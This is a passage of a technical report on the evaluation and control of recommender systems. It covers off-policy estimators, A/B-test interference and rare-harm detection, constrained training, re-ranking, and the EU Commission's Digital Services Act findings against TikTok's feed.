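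In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) measured how misleading the usual offline test can be. They used KuaiRec, a public data set from Kuaishou, because one part of it has reactions from 1,411 users to nearly all of 3,327 videos, covering 99.6 percent of the possible pairs. They trained dozens of models on a much sparser part of the data, ranked them with the usual test, and then ranked them again on the nearly complete part. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

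On KuaiRec, $\tau$ was negative in every version of the test, from −0.17 to −0.59. At −0.5, the usual test ranks the worse of two models higher three times out of four. The model that did best on the nearly complete data came 35th in one of the less misleading versions of the test. On film ratings from the MovieLens website, where the researchers mainly wanted to know which models put very interesting films in the top ten, $\tau$ was positive but never above 0.29.

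The reversal on KuaiRec may be partly an artefact. The data aren't in time order, so the researchers couldn't test the models on behaviour that came after the training data, and some of the models used watch time as a rating. The models were also much simpler than a large platform's networks. Even so, a test that can reverse the models' order on one data set and is only weakly right on another is not a sound basis for choosing what to launch.

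### Estimating the reward a policy would have earned

Off-policy evaluation uses old logs to estimate how much reward a new policy would have earned. It relies on the same importance weights that YouTube used in training. If the old policy $\beta$ showed item $a_i$ in state $s_i$ and earned the reward $r_i$, the inverse-propensity estimate for a new policy $\pi$ is

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\beta(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

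The "propensity" is the old policy's probability of showing the item. In *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024) explain why this estimate is right on average if the old policy had some chance of showing every item the new one might show. A team that must make one decision from one log can still get an inaccurate estimate.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 recommendations. The new policy is half as likely as the old one to make 990 of them, and 50 times as likely to make the other 10. People click on a tenth of recommendations on average, and 99 of the 990 were clicked. The estimate of the new policy's click rate then depends on how many of the other 10 were clicked.

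| Clicks among the 10 | Chance of this happening | Estimated click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 5% |
| 1 | 39% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% |
| 3 or more | 7% | 20% or more |

The effective sample size measures how much information is left after weighting:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(990 \times 0.5 + 10 \times 50)^2}{990 \times 0.25 + 10 \times 2500} = \frac{995^2}{25{,}247.5} \approx 39$$

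The estimate is about as precise as a click rate measured on 39 recommendations that the new policy itself made. Its margin of error is roughly 9 percentage points, compared with 2 points for 1,000 such recommendations.

The self-normalised version divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of events:

$$\hat V_{\text{SNIPS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Self-normalising corrects for logs that by chance contain too many heavily weighted events. If the log had 20 of these events instead of 10, and people clicked on a tenth of them and a tenth of the others, the ordinary estimate would be 14.9 percent and the self-normalised one 10 percent. In the original example the weights already average 0.995, so normalising changes almost nothing. Gupta and colleagues note that the self-normalised estimate is unbiased only as the log becomes very large.

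The doubly robust version adds a model $\hat r$ that predicts the reward. It starts from the predicted reward of the new policy's choices and uses the weighted log to correct the model's errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big[\, w_i\big(r_i - \hat r(s_i,a_i)\big) + \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s_i)\, \hat r(s_i,a) \Big]$$

The doubly robust version can help a lot if its model explains much of the variation, as when football fans predictably watch football clips for longer. In the click example, no model can predict which of ten similar people will click, so even a perfect model would predict 10 percent for everyone, and the estimates in the table would stay the same. According to Gupta and colleagues, the doubly robust version doesn't always reduce the variance, and plain weighting sometimes does better.

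### Comparing two policies directly

Platforms mostly want to know whether a candidate is better than the policy they already use. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, estimate this difference in one step:

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid s_i) - \pi_{\text{live}}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\beta(a_i \mid s_i)}\; r_i$$

Here $\beta$ is the policy that produced the log, often the live policy with some extra randomness. An event drops out of the sum if the candidate and the live policy are equally likely to make the logged recommendation. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two estimates' variances minus twice their covariance. If each estimate has a standard error of 5 points and their correlation is 0.9, the difference has a standard error of 2.2 points. With a correlation of 0.4, it would be 5.5 points, larger than that of either estimate alone. The method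 is therefore less useful the more a candidate differs from the live policy.

Gupta is more cautious and calls a new ranking safe only if it performs at least as well as the current one. Training then maximises a lower bound on the new ranking's performance instead of the estimate itself, so a ranking that depends on ten lucky clicks scores badly. The guarantee fails if people don't click the way the method assumes, and Gupta also develops a version without this assumption.

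Better logs would help more than better formulas, but collecting them can make recommendations worse. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that the policy collecting the data also serves real users, so a company wants its recommendations to be good as well as informative. *ACT* (2025) compromises by randomizing only a small fraction of requests. On these, the system draws two candidate items at random for a prominent position and shows the user one of them. To test a formula, the system gives each event a weight of 2 if the formula would have chosen the displayed item and 0 if it would have chosen the other. A thousand such events have an effective sample size of about 500. Shuffling the whole page would give more information but would make the page noticeably worse.

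### Slates and long sessions

Slates and sessions both drastically reduce the effective sample size. If the old policy arranged ten items in random order, any particular order would appear about once in 3.6 million requests. Engineers can get more matches by assuming that each position on the page contributes separately to the reward, but this assumption fails when one thumbnail draws clicks away from another.

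The weights of the recommendations in a session are multiplied together. Suppose the two policies differ only mildly, so that each recommendation has a weight of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. A thousand single recommendations then have an effective sample size of 800. Each additional step reduces the effective sample size by a fifth, so a million sessions of 50 clips have an effective sample size of about 14. Dropping or capping some of the weights, as YouTube and VK did in training, makes the estimate steadier, but the estimate then describes a slightly different policy from the one the engineers want to test.

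### Simulated users

A simulator replaces the user with a program. The policy recommends a clip, and the program calculates whether the simulated user watches it and how their interests change. RecSim, which Google released in 2019, lets researchers write the rules for how simulated users choose and change. KuaiSim, from 2023, builds on Kuaishou's data and also models when people leave the app and come back. In newer simulators, a language model predicts what a person would do from a description of that person.

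Rawat says reinforcement learning researchers are used to "simulator omnipotence", because they can generate as much data as they like from any policy they want to study. He also lists reliance on accurate simulators as one limit of the field's successes. Nobody has exact rules for simulating how a person will react to recommended videos.

Engineers can validate a simulator by comparing its click rates, session lengths and return visits with real logs that they didn't train it on. This only shows how well it imitates people in situations that the old policy created. Suppose the old policy never showed more than three football clips in a row, and real fans would watch each of the first three for 60 seconds, then halve their viewing time with every further clip. The simulator has no data beyond the third clip and predicts 60 seconds for every later one.

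| Ten clips | Simulated viewing | Real viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Football and baking in turn | 450 seconds | 450 seconds |
| Football only | 600 seconds | 240 seconds |

A policy trained in this simulator will learn to show only football. The simulator could pass every check against the old logs, because the error affects only sequences that the logs don't contain. Such errors are more dangerous in reinforcement learning than in a forecast, because training searches for whatever earns the most simulated reward. In Carroll and colleagues' experiment on preference shifts, a learned user model similarly gave the worse policy more than twice its true score.

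Training several simulators and distrusting results on which they disagree can help, but in this example they might all make the same mistake about the fourth football clip. A more demanding check is to run the simulator on pairs of policies that the platform has already compared live and see whether its results match. Language models used as simulators were probably trained on a lot of text about famous films, perhaps including the public ratings that researchers use for validation. They may therefore predict those ratings well but still predict poorly how a tired person reacts to a clip uploaded an hour ago.

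### Measuring a tenth of a percent

An A/B test assigns users at random to the current system or the candidate and compares the averages. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

users, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between users. If the standard deviation of time spent in an app is as large as the average, detecting a change of 1 percent takes 160,000 users per group. Detecting 0.1 percent takes 16 million. Adjusting for how much each person used the app before the test can reduce these numbers, by about half if the correlation with earlier use is 0.7.

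Jeunen and Ustimenko tested a policy trained with their method for 14 days. The test covered 14.8 million users of a large short-video platform. The reward the policy was trained on rose by between 0.14 and 0.32 percent (95 percent confidence interval). The interval for retention ran from −0.04 to +0.06 percent, so even a test this large couldn't show whether people became slightly more or less likely to stay. The retention gains that Kuaishou reported for OneRec are about as large as this uncertainty.

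Short tests can also overstate a new policy's lasting effect, because users may be curious about anything new. Suppose a new feed's novelty raises watch time by 1 percent in the first week, and the gain halves every week. A two-week test would show an average gain of 0.75 percent, but by the eighth week the gain would be less than 0.01 percent. Effects don't always fade. In Google's exploration trial, the advantage of training on exploration data was still growing after three months. *The Price of Isolation*, which describes tests by Snap's engineers on a large content platform, found that the losses caused by a smaller catalogue stayed stable over two months.

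### Outcomes that take months

Some effects, such as people abandoning the app or losing interest in other topics, appear only after a test would normally end. A long-term holdout can help measure these effects by keeping a small random group of users on the old system for months after everyone else has switched. Engineers then have to maintain the old system and decide whether to keep training its model. If they freeze the model, it becomes outdated and the new system looks better than it is. If they keep training it on everyone's logs, it learns from data that the new policy produced, and the two systems become more alike.

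People who leave can also distort the comparison. Suppose 90 users spend 60 minutes a day in an app and 10 light users spend 5 minutes, for an average of 54.5. A new policy drives away half the light users and changes nothing else. The average among people who still open the app rises to 57.1 minutes, an apparent gain of almost 5 percent. The average among everyone who was in the group at the start falls by 0.5 percent.

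To avoid waiting for long-term outcomes, platforms look for surrogates, short-term measures that predict them. Pinterest's rewards for early actions that predict retention use the same idea. A surrogate is reliable only if the new policy affects the long-term outcome through the surrogate and leaves the relationship between the two unchanged. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, session length would be a bad surrogate because it can rise just as much when a feed becomes harder to put down as when it becomes more worthwhile. Facebook said it had tested its "meaningful social interactions" score three times before launch, but within months it found that the score was reducing daily use on Android phones in India.

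Engineers can check a surrogate against past experiments that ran long enough to measure the real outcome. But if the long-term effects were around 0.05 percent and each experiment measured them to within 0.05 percent, much of the variation in the results would be noise, and the comparison would look much the same for a good surrogate as for a bad one.

### When the two groups affect each other

An A/B test relies on one group's policy not affecting the other group. On a social platform, it often does. Suppose half of all users get a new policy that leads them to post 10 percent more. Feeds in both groups then contain about 5 percent more posts from friends. People in both groups read more, so the test shows no difference between them, even though a full launch would increase reading.

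Creators also respond to what a platform promotes, but a policy that reaches 1 percent of viewers gives them little reason to change. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the resulting bias as

$$\text{Bias}(\rho) = \tau_{\text{exp}}(\rho) - \tau^{*}$$

where $\tau_{\text{exp}}(\rho)$ is the effect measured when a share $\rho$ of users has the new policy, and $\tau^{*}$ is the effect after everyone has it and the platform has adjusted. They argue that the bias usually favours the old system. At Roblox, a new thumbnail format made no significant difference in tests before each of two launches, but the company's analyses after the launches found an improvement. One possible reason is that creators had redesigned their thumbnails to suit the new format. Changes to the ranking objective also did better after launch than in the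 tests. Zheng and Zhao give no figures, and once everyone has the new version there is no control group, so a seasonal change could look like an improvement.

Snap directly measured how creators respond to reaching fewer viewers. Its engineers gave every group the same policy and changed only the share of viewers a creator's posts could reach. Creators who could reach 10 percent of viewers got 32.1 percent less viewing time on their exploration content than creators who could reach 70 percent, and they posted 2.4 percent less. In a smaller group, with 2 percent of creators and 2 percent of viewers, viewing time was 46.3 percent lower and creators posted 3.6 percent less.

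The models in a test can also affect each other through their training data, because platforms usually train both on the combined logs of both groups. Suppose the candidate explores more, which reduces its users' watch time by 0.1 percent, and the good videos it finds then add 0.4 percent for users of any model trained on that data. A full launch would increase watch time by 0.3 percent. In the test, the old model is also trained on the shared logs, so both groups gain the 0.4 percent but only the candidate's group loses the 0.1 percent. The candidate therefore appears 0.1 percent worse than the old model, and the platform rejects a better policy.

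Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this symbiosis bias. In their simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, the bias at worst exaggerated how often people accepted an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. They also looked for it in a live test on a global recommender, which showed more recently published content to a quarter of the platform, divided by country. Engagement with recent content rose more in control countries that watched much the same videos as the treated countries. In the treated countries, this overlap made almost no difference. The pattern fits training data leaking only from treated to control countries, but countries with similar tastes may also react alike to the same football tournament or film release. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence isn't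 fully rigorous.

### Keeping the groups apart

Several designs reduce this interference, but each has its own cost.

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Split training data | Each model learns only from its own group | Less data, which may harm one model more than the other |
| Cluster randomisation | Whole countries or groups of similar users get the same policy | Far fewer independent units, and clusters still overlap |
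| Split users and items | Each group has its own creators as well as its own data | A smaller catalogue for everyone in the test |
| Switchback | All users alternate between the two policies | Effects carry over from one period to the next |
| Weighted training | Each model gives less weight to data it probably wouldn't have produced | Requires an estimate of where each example came from |

In the setting shown in Brennan and colleagues' simulations, splitting users and items removed the most bias and cluster randomisation the least. Cluster randomisation added no new bias in the other direction, because each model kept all of its data, but it makes small effects very hard to measure. If two users in the same country have a correlation of only 0.001 in how much they watch, clusters of a million people multiply the number of users needed by about 1,000. Detecting a change of 0.1 percent would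 then take 16 billion users per group instead of 16 million.

Si (2023) proposed the weighted method in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* and found in simulations that it had less bias and variance than other methods. Brennan and colleagues object that the probabilities it requires may be hard to estimate in practice. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that completely isolating the groups is often infeasible.

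Snap's engineers calculated how much isolation costs. Let $p$ be the share of the catalogue that remains. If the quality of the best matches has a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a few items suit a user far better than all the others, the loss of engagement is approximately

$$L = 1 - p^{1/\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant estimated from data. The loss doesn't depend on the size of the platform, so a billion videos are no protection. With a seventh of the reference group's catalogue, viewing time on exploration content was 12.3 percent lower. With one thirty-fifth, it was 29.8 percent lower, more than the 21.3 percent that the formula predicts. The whole feed suffered much less, because people watched more established content instead.

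Both groups in such a test lose about the same amount, so much of the loss cancels out when they are compared. But the test still measures the policy on a poorer platform than the one where it will run. To keep the loss of viewing time below 5 percent, each group would need 47 percent of all users and creators. To keep the loss of completed views below the same limit, each would need about 62 percent, which is impossible with two groups.

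### A live test of shared training data

*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure the bias from shared data on a live advertising system. The system, run by the researchers' company, bids for advertising space while a page loads, so a log entry exists only if the model chose an advertisement and won the auction. For two days, the new model served all the traffic in the test and trained only on its own data, which gave the researchers a reference free of interference. For another two days, the old and new models shared the traffic. The researchers then trained four models on different selections from these mixed logs and ran them alongside the reference for three days.

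| Training data | Cost per click | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, own data only | 19.58 (13.33–32.16) | 1.19% (0.71–1.78) |
| All shared logs | 9.73 (5.95–20.08) | 3.13% (1.48–5.25) |
| Split logs | 10.74 (7.08–16.59) | 2.58% (1.71–3.57) |
| Filtered by bid price | 20.02 (12.16–34.61) | 1.97% (1.20–2.98) |
| Filtered by bid price and choice of advertisement | 24.94 (10.78–131.49) | 0.79% (0.12–1.77) |

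The filters discard examples from the old model on which the new one would have bid too little or ranked the advertisement too low. Both filtered models came closer to the reference than the models with shared or split logs, but the intervals are so wide that much of the ranking could be due to chance, and the test covered only one advertiser. The model with split logs had no data from the old model, yet it was almost as far from the reference as the model that used all the data. This may be because it had less data or because the reference was trained on data from earlier days. The test therefore can't show how much of the difference came from shared data.

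The result was clearer in the same paper's simulation, where sharing all logs changed the new policy about eight times as much as splitting them did. The best results came from keeping only the old model's examples in which both models would have chosen the same advertisement, about a fifth of them.

A simpler check is to raise the new policy's share of users in stages. Zheng and Zhao recommend including a stage with users split evenly between the two policies. If the measured effect grows as the share rises, it will probably keep growing after launch.

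### Harms that an average hides

Suppose people spend an average of 60 minutes a day in an app. A new policy increases the time one user in 1,000 spends there from four hours a day to eight, and doesn't affect anyone else. Average time rises by 0.24 minutes, or 0.4 percent, which is larger than many of the gains that lead platforms to launch new models. If time in the app is the target, this harm appears in the test results as a success.

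A platform could instead count the harm itself, for example by recording how many users report that the app keeps them from sleeping. For a harm with rate $p_1$ under the old policy and $p_2$ under the new one, the number of users needed in each group is about

$$n \approx 7.85\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

again for an 80 percent chance of detection.

| Rate under the old policy | Rate under the new policy | Users needed per group |
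|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 in 100 | 163,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 16.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000,000 | 23.5 million |

A large platform could easily detect the harm in the second row if it recorded every case. But if it relied on a survey that one user in 100 answers, it would need 23.5 million users per group instead of 235,000. Most tests would probably miss the harm in the third row, though it would affect 4,000 more people on a platform with 400 million users.

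A harm concentrated in one group is easier to detect if that group is tested separately. Suppose a policy doubles a risk of 1 in 10,000 for teenagers, who make up 5 percent of users, and does not change the risk for anyone else. Detecting the increase among teenagers requires 4.7 million users of all ages in each test arm, while detecting it in the overall rate requires about 64 million. But a platform that checks 100 groups at the usual 5 percent significance level will get about five false alarms even if the policy is harmless. A threshold strict enough to prevent most of these requires about 2.4 times as many users.

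In the test with 235,000 users per group, the new policy would harm about 24 additional people before the result was clear. The platform would mostly have to find smaller increases after launch, which it could do only if it had kept a holdout of users on the old policy. With a holdout of 1 percent of 400 million users, it would have roughly an even chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 1.1 in 10,000.

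## What operators can adjust, and what European regulators ask of them

Live tests can miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000, so operators also try to limit what a policy can do. They can change what the network learns, block or reorder its recommendations, give users controls, and withdraw a version that goes wrong. In the European Union, the largest platforms also have to assess the risks of their recommenders and show that their safeguards work.

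### Changing the reward

Engineers can intervene earliest by changing the reward. Facebook lowered the weight of "angry" reactions, and Kuaishou multiplied the scores of content-farm videos by a factor below 1. Such changes make an outcome less likely but don't rule it out. For example, halving a farm video's score from 0.4 to 0.2 still leaves it ahead of an ordinary video that scores 0.15.

Kuaishou's engineers would like to handle most problems by changing the reward. In the *OneRec Technical Report*, they write that teams used to fix each problem at a single stage of the old pipeline, and that inconsistencies between the stages led to "a recurring cycle of unexpected problems emerging alternately". With OneRec, they argue, a team only has to add its goal to the reward.

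They have a point, because a single network has no separate retrieval stage that can undo the work of the ranking stage. But OneRec went through a similar cycle. Reinforcement learning filled its output with invalid IDs, so the engineers added a format reward. OneRec also showed too many farm videos, so they added a penalty. When the second version handled all of a user's requests, comments rose and views of new videos fell by more than a third. These fixes are terms in a reward instead of rules in a pipeline, which probably makes them easier to find and test together. The engineers still call their reward system "very rudimentary", and a term that fixes one problem can still cause another.

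### Adding constraints during training

A platform that wants a firmer limit can maximise watch time while keeping other totals, such as follows, above a floor. Training usually turns this into a single objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \ J_{\text{watch}}(\pi) + \sum_k \lambda_k \big(J_k(\pi) - c_k\big)$$

Here $c_k$ is the floor for total $k$, and the multiplier $\lambda_k$ is the price of falling short of it. After each update of the policy, the multiplier changes too:

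$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(c_k - J_k(\pi))\big)$$

The multiplier rises while the policy is below the floor and falls once the policy is above it, at a rate set by $\eta$. *LWGR* (2026) uses this kind of rule to keep a generative recommender from becoming worse than a reference model. Engineers no longer have to tune the multiplier by hand, but they still have to choose the floor.

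An example with invented numbers shows how a constraint can move the pressure to something else. A platform has three kinds of clip.

| | Viewing time per clip | Follows per 1,000 views | Reports per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pranks | 60 seconds | 4 | 1 |
| Feuds between creators | 55 seconds | 10 | 8 |
| Craft tutorials | 40 seconds | 10 | 1 |

The mix with the most viewing time depends on the constraints.

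| Constraint | Best mix | Viewing time per clip | Follows | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only pranks | 60 seconds | 4 | 1 |
| At least 7 follows | Half pranks, half feuds | 57.5 seconds | 7 | 4.5 |
| At least 7 follows and at most 1 report | Half pranks, half tutorials | 50 seconds | 7 | 1 |

The minimum for follows works, but reports more than quadruple because feuds are the easiest way to get follows. A second constraint fixes this but reduces viewing by 7.5 seconds per clip. The optimization pressure then shifts to outcomes the platform still doesn't constrain.

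The floor also holds only on average. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a multiplier that starts at zero, the policy shows only pranks until the multiplier reaches 0.9, then only feuds. The multiplier drops to 0.6, the policy goes back to pranks, and this repeats. Follows alternate between 4 and 10 and average 7. Real networks change more gradually, but a floor for the whole platform still allows some users to get almost only feuds.

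*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes an offline test at Kuaishou of a policy trained on watch time and other user actions, each with its own multiplier. Compared with a policy that imitated the logs, estimated watch time rose by 1.7 percent, but the "hate" signal, a strong form of dislike, rose by 28.1 percent. The objective included this signal, but users gave it in only 0.048 percent of views, so the much more frequent watch-time signal outweighed it. When the researchers trained a separate critic for each action, "hate" fell to 8.5 percent below the imitating policy's level. These figures are estimates from weighted logs, and such estimates are least reliable for events this rare.

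Choosing the floor is also hard. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) describes a system that kept its multiplier fixed because the engineers couldn't say where the floor should be. With a fixed multiplier, the objective is a weighted sum again and doesn't guarantee a minimum.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Engineers can also limit how far a new policy $\pi$ moves from a policy $\pi_0$ that they trust, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two sets of probabilities are:

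$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} \le \epsilon$$

This gives a guarantee for each state. If the trusted policy shows diet videos 5 percent of the time and $\epsilon$ is 0.02, the new policy can't show them more than about 10 percent of the time. But if engineers treat each new version as the trusted policy for the next one, the share can reach about 16 percent in the next version and keep rising after that.

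The best policy under such a limit has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{A(s,a)/\lambda}$$

$A$ is the advantage, or how much better the clip does than expected, and $\lambda$ is the multiplier for the limit. With an advantage of 2, a multiplier of 1 makes a clip 7.4 times as likely before rescaling, while a multiplier of 10 makes it only 1.2 times as likely. A clip that the trusted policy never shows keeps a probability of zero, however large its advantage.

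Cai and colleagues used this idea to balance two goals. They trained one policy to increase shares, downloads and comments, then trained a second to increase watch time while staying close to the first. The table compares the live results with those of Kuaishou's supervised ranker.

| Policy | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single weighted reward | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
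| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Watch time, close to the interactions policy | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage policy did better than the single reward on every measure, and Kuaishou launched it fully. Comments still fell under the two-stage policy, probably because its first policy got the same reward for a share as for a comment and could earn it through shares instead. The researchers treat a 1 percent change in interactions as significant, so only the drop in comments under the single reward is clearly significant. The comparison covered one day, and the models were no longer learning.

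Gupta's safety rule requires a new ranking policy to do at least as well as the current one. This protects a platform from launching a worse policy, but if the current policy already harms people, a new one that does the same harm would pass.

### Filtering and re-ranking

Filters act on individual items after training. If a platform keeps a list of banned videos and checks every recommendation against it, those videos don't appear. Filtering is less reliable when a classifier has to recognise the harmful videos. Suppose 1,000 of a million new videos are harmful, and a classifier catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It removes 950 harmful videos and 9,990 harmless ones, and 50 harmful ones get through. If those 50 hold people's attention, training will make the network recommend them more often. A filter also prevents the log from recording how people would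 react to what it removed, so the network has little data on those reactions if the platform later relaxes the rule.

Some content is harmless in small amounts but can be harmful in large ones, so platforms also vary what the feed shows. A common method fills the feed one item at a time and lowers the score of any candidate that resembles the items already in it. Suppose two diet videos score 0.90 and 0.88 and a baking video scores 0.70. With a penalty of 0.3 for repeating a topic, the second diet video drops to 0.58 and the baking video takes second place.

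Re-ranking of this kind guarantees variety only within each list. If someone watches 200 clips a day in batches of ten, two diet videos per batch add up to 40 a day. A daily exposure limit counts videos across batches, but only those the classifier recognises. If the limit is five and the classifier recognises 80 percent of the 40 diet videos, the person sees five of the 32 it recognises and all eight it misses, for a total of 13.

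A generative recommender can adjust the balance between goals while it produces a list. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a multiplier that changes after every choice. It rises quickly when the list is falling behind on a secondary goal and declines smoothly once the list is on track. This method solves the allocation problem only approximately, so a platform that needs a strict limit would still have to check the finished list.

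### A re-ranking experiment on X

Re-ranking can also affect people's attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this without X's cooperation in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). They ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users in July and August 2024, during the US presidential campaign. A browser extension sent posts from the participants' feeds to a language model, which checked them for eight kinds of antidemocratic or hostile partisan content. For a week, the extension moved such posts up in some participants' feeds and down in others'.

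According to Northeastern University, people who saw less of this content rated the opposing party about 2 points warmer on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more rated the party about 2 points cooler. The researchers removed no posts, so participants could still reach all of them by scrolling. The Decoder reports that the researchers compare the shift to about three years of change in the United States.

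This is good evidence that the position of hostile posts matters, because users were randomly assigned to see more or fewer of them. But two points is a small change for an individual, and ten days is too short to show whether it lasts. The experiment also ran during an unusually tense campaign, with an attempt on Donald Trump's life and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on hostility to the other party when they switched X's whole algorithm on or off for seven weeks. Both results can be right, since switching the whole algorithm changes many things about a feed at once, while this experiment changed only the position of hostile posts.

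### Settings for users

If someone blocks an author on X, a filter removes that author's posts. A "not interested" button usually has a weaker effect, because the system may treat the press as only one signal among many. Someone who presses it once and then watches ten similar videos to the end has also given the system ten signals to show more of them.

A setting also protects only the people who find and use it. A chronological feed does nothing for people who stay with the default, and those who switch to it still follow accounts they added because of earlier recommendations.

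### Guardrail metrics and rollback

A guardrail metric can stop a launch even if the main metric improves. At YouTube, a system described in *ACT* enforces such limits automatically. It searches for the smallest change to the ranking formula's weights that keeps every guardrail metric above its floor, and repeats the search regularly, for example daily. Each experimental model gets its own corrected formula, so engineers can compare models that all meet the same limits.

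To test the system, YouTube's engineers ran a model they knew would reduce one protected metric. The metric fell by 13.40 percent with fixed weights and by 2.25 percent with automatic correction. The smaller drop was still nearly three times the shift that routine retraining causes. The correction relies on an offline estimate, which had a correlation of 0.82 with live results across 100 earlier A/B tests and so accounted for about two-thirds of their variation.

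A guardrail can also miss small losses that add up over many launches. If 50 launches each lower a metric by 0.1 percent, too little for the tests to detect, the total loss is almost 5 percent. Comparing the current system with a long-term holdout would reveal this loss, which comparisons between successive versions would not show.

*AutoLR* (2026) describes a related problem in a system where language-model agents propose and implement changes to a recommender, and fixed, rule-based programs run and evaluate those changes. Random variation makes some useless changes look like improvements. Later experiments build on any such change the system keeps, so removing it also casts doubt on their results. The agents work only offline, and people still control live tests and launch decisions.

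Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version of the model, works well for a sudden failure if the platform saved that version's parameters and settings. But the restored model will keep training on recent logs, which contain the faulty version's recommendations unless engineers exclude them. Rollback also can't undo what users and creators did in the meantime, such as following certain accounts or adopting a certain style.

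### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Four of its articles bear directly on recommenders.

- Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems. They have to name the most significant criteria and explain their relative importance.
- Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option for each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling.
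- Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to minors, public health and mental wellbeing.
- Article 35 requires them to reduce these risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

The first two duties are easy to check but reveal little about a neural network. A platform can truthfully state that it uses viewing time and likes, while the learned embeddings that turn them into recommendations remain unreadable. Article 38 requires platforms to offer the option but doesn't require them to make it the default. The duties on risk go further because they cover the system's effects on people.

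### The findings against TikTok

The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. It has since issued several sets of preliminary findings, which are accusations that the company can answer, not decisions that it broke the law.

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender on TikTok encourage compulsive use (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission believes TikTok ignored important warning signs in its risk assessment, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. It considers the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and says parental controls require time and skill from parents. It wants TikTok to phase out features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night,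 and adapt the recommender.

In July 2026 the European Commission added preliminary findings on minors' accounts, saying that TikTok should stop recommending minors' content to other users through the For You feed. It accused Instagram and Facebook of addictive design the same month, as MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported.

The findings of 6 November 2026 are about the recommender itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which people who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* summarises two objections to TikTok's safeguards: its measures to diversify the feed don't reduce repetition enough, and the "not interested" button may be inadequate because the algorithm gives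 more weight to viewing time.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would be the most drastic change. In the short-video data that Cai and colleagues used, people liked 1.6 percent of the videos and commented on 0.24 percent, so for most views, a system without viewing time would have no like or comment to learn from. It might also recommend more videos that provoke reactions. The effects would depend largely on whether TikTok had to remove viewing time from the model's inputs, its training target or both.

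TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresent the platform's architecture and its commitment to safety. Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* quotes the statement.

TikTok can now examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, while the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services. If the Commission confirms its view, it can adopt a non-compliance decision and impose a fine of up to 6 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover (IT-Online, *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm*, 2026). The Commission can also close a case without a fine by accepting binding commitments, as it did in December 2025 for the part of this investigation that dealt with advertising transparency.

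### The inquiry into X's recommender

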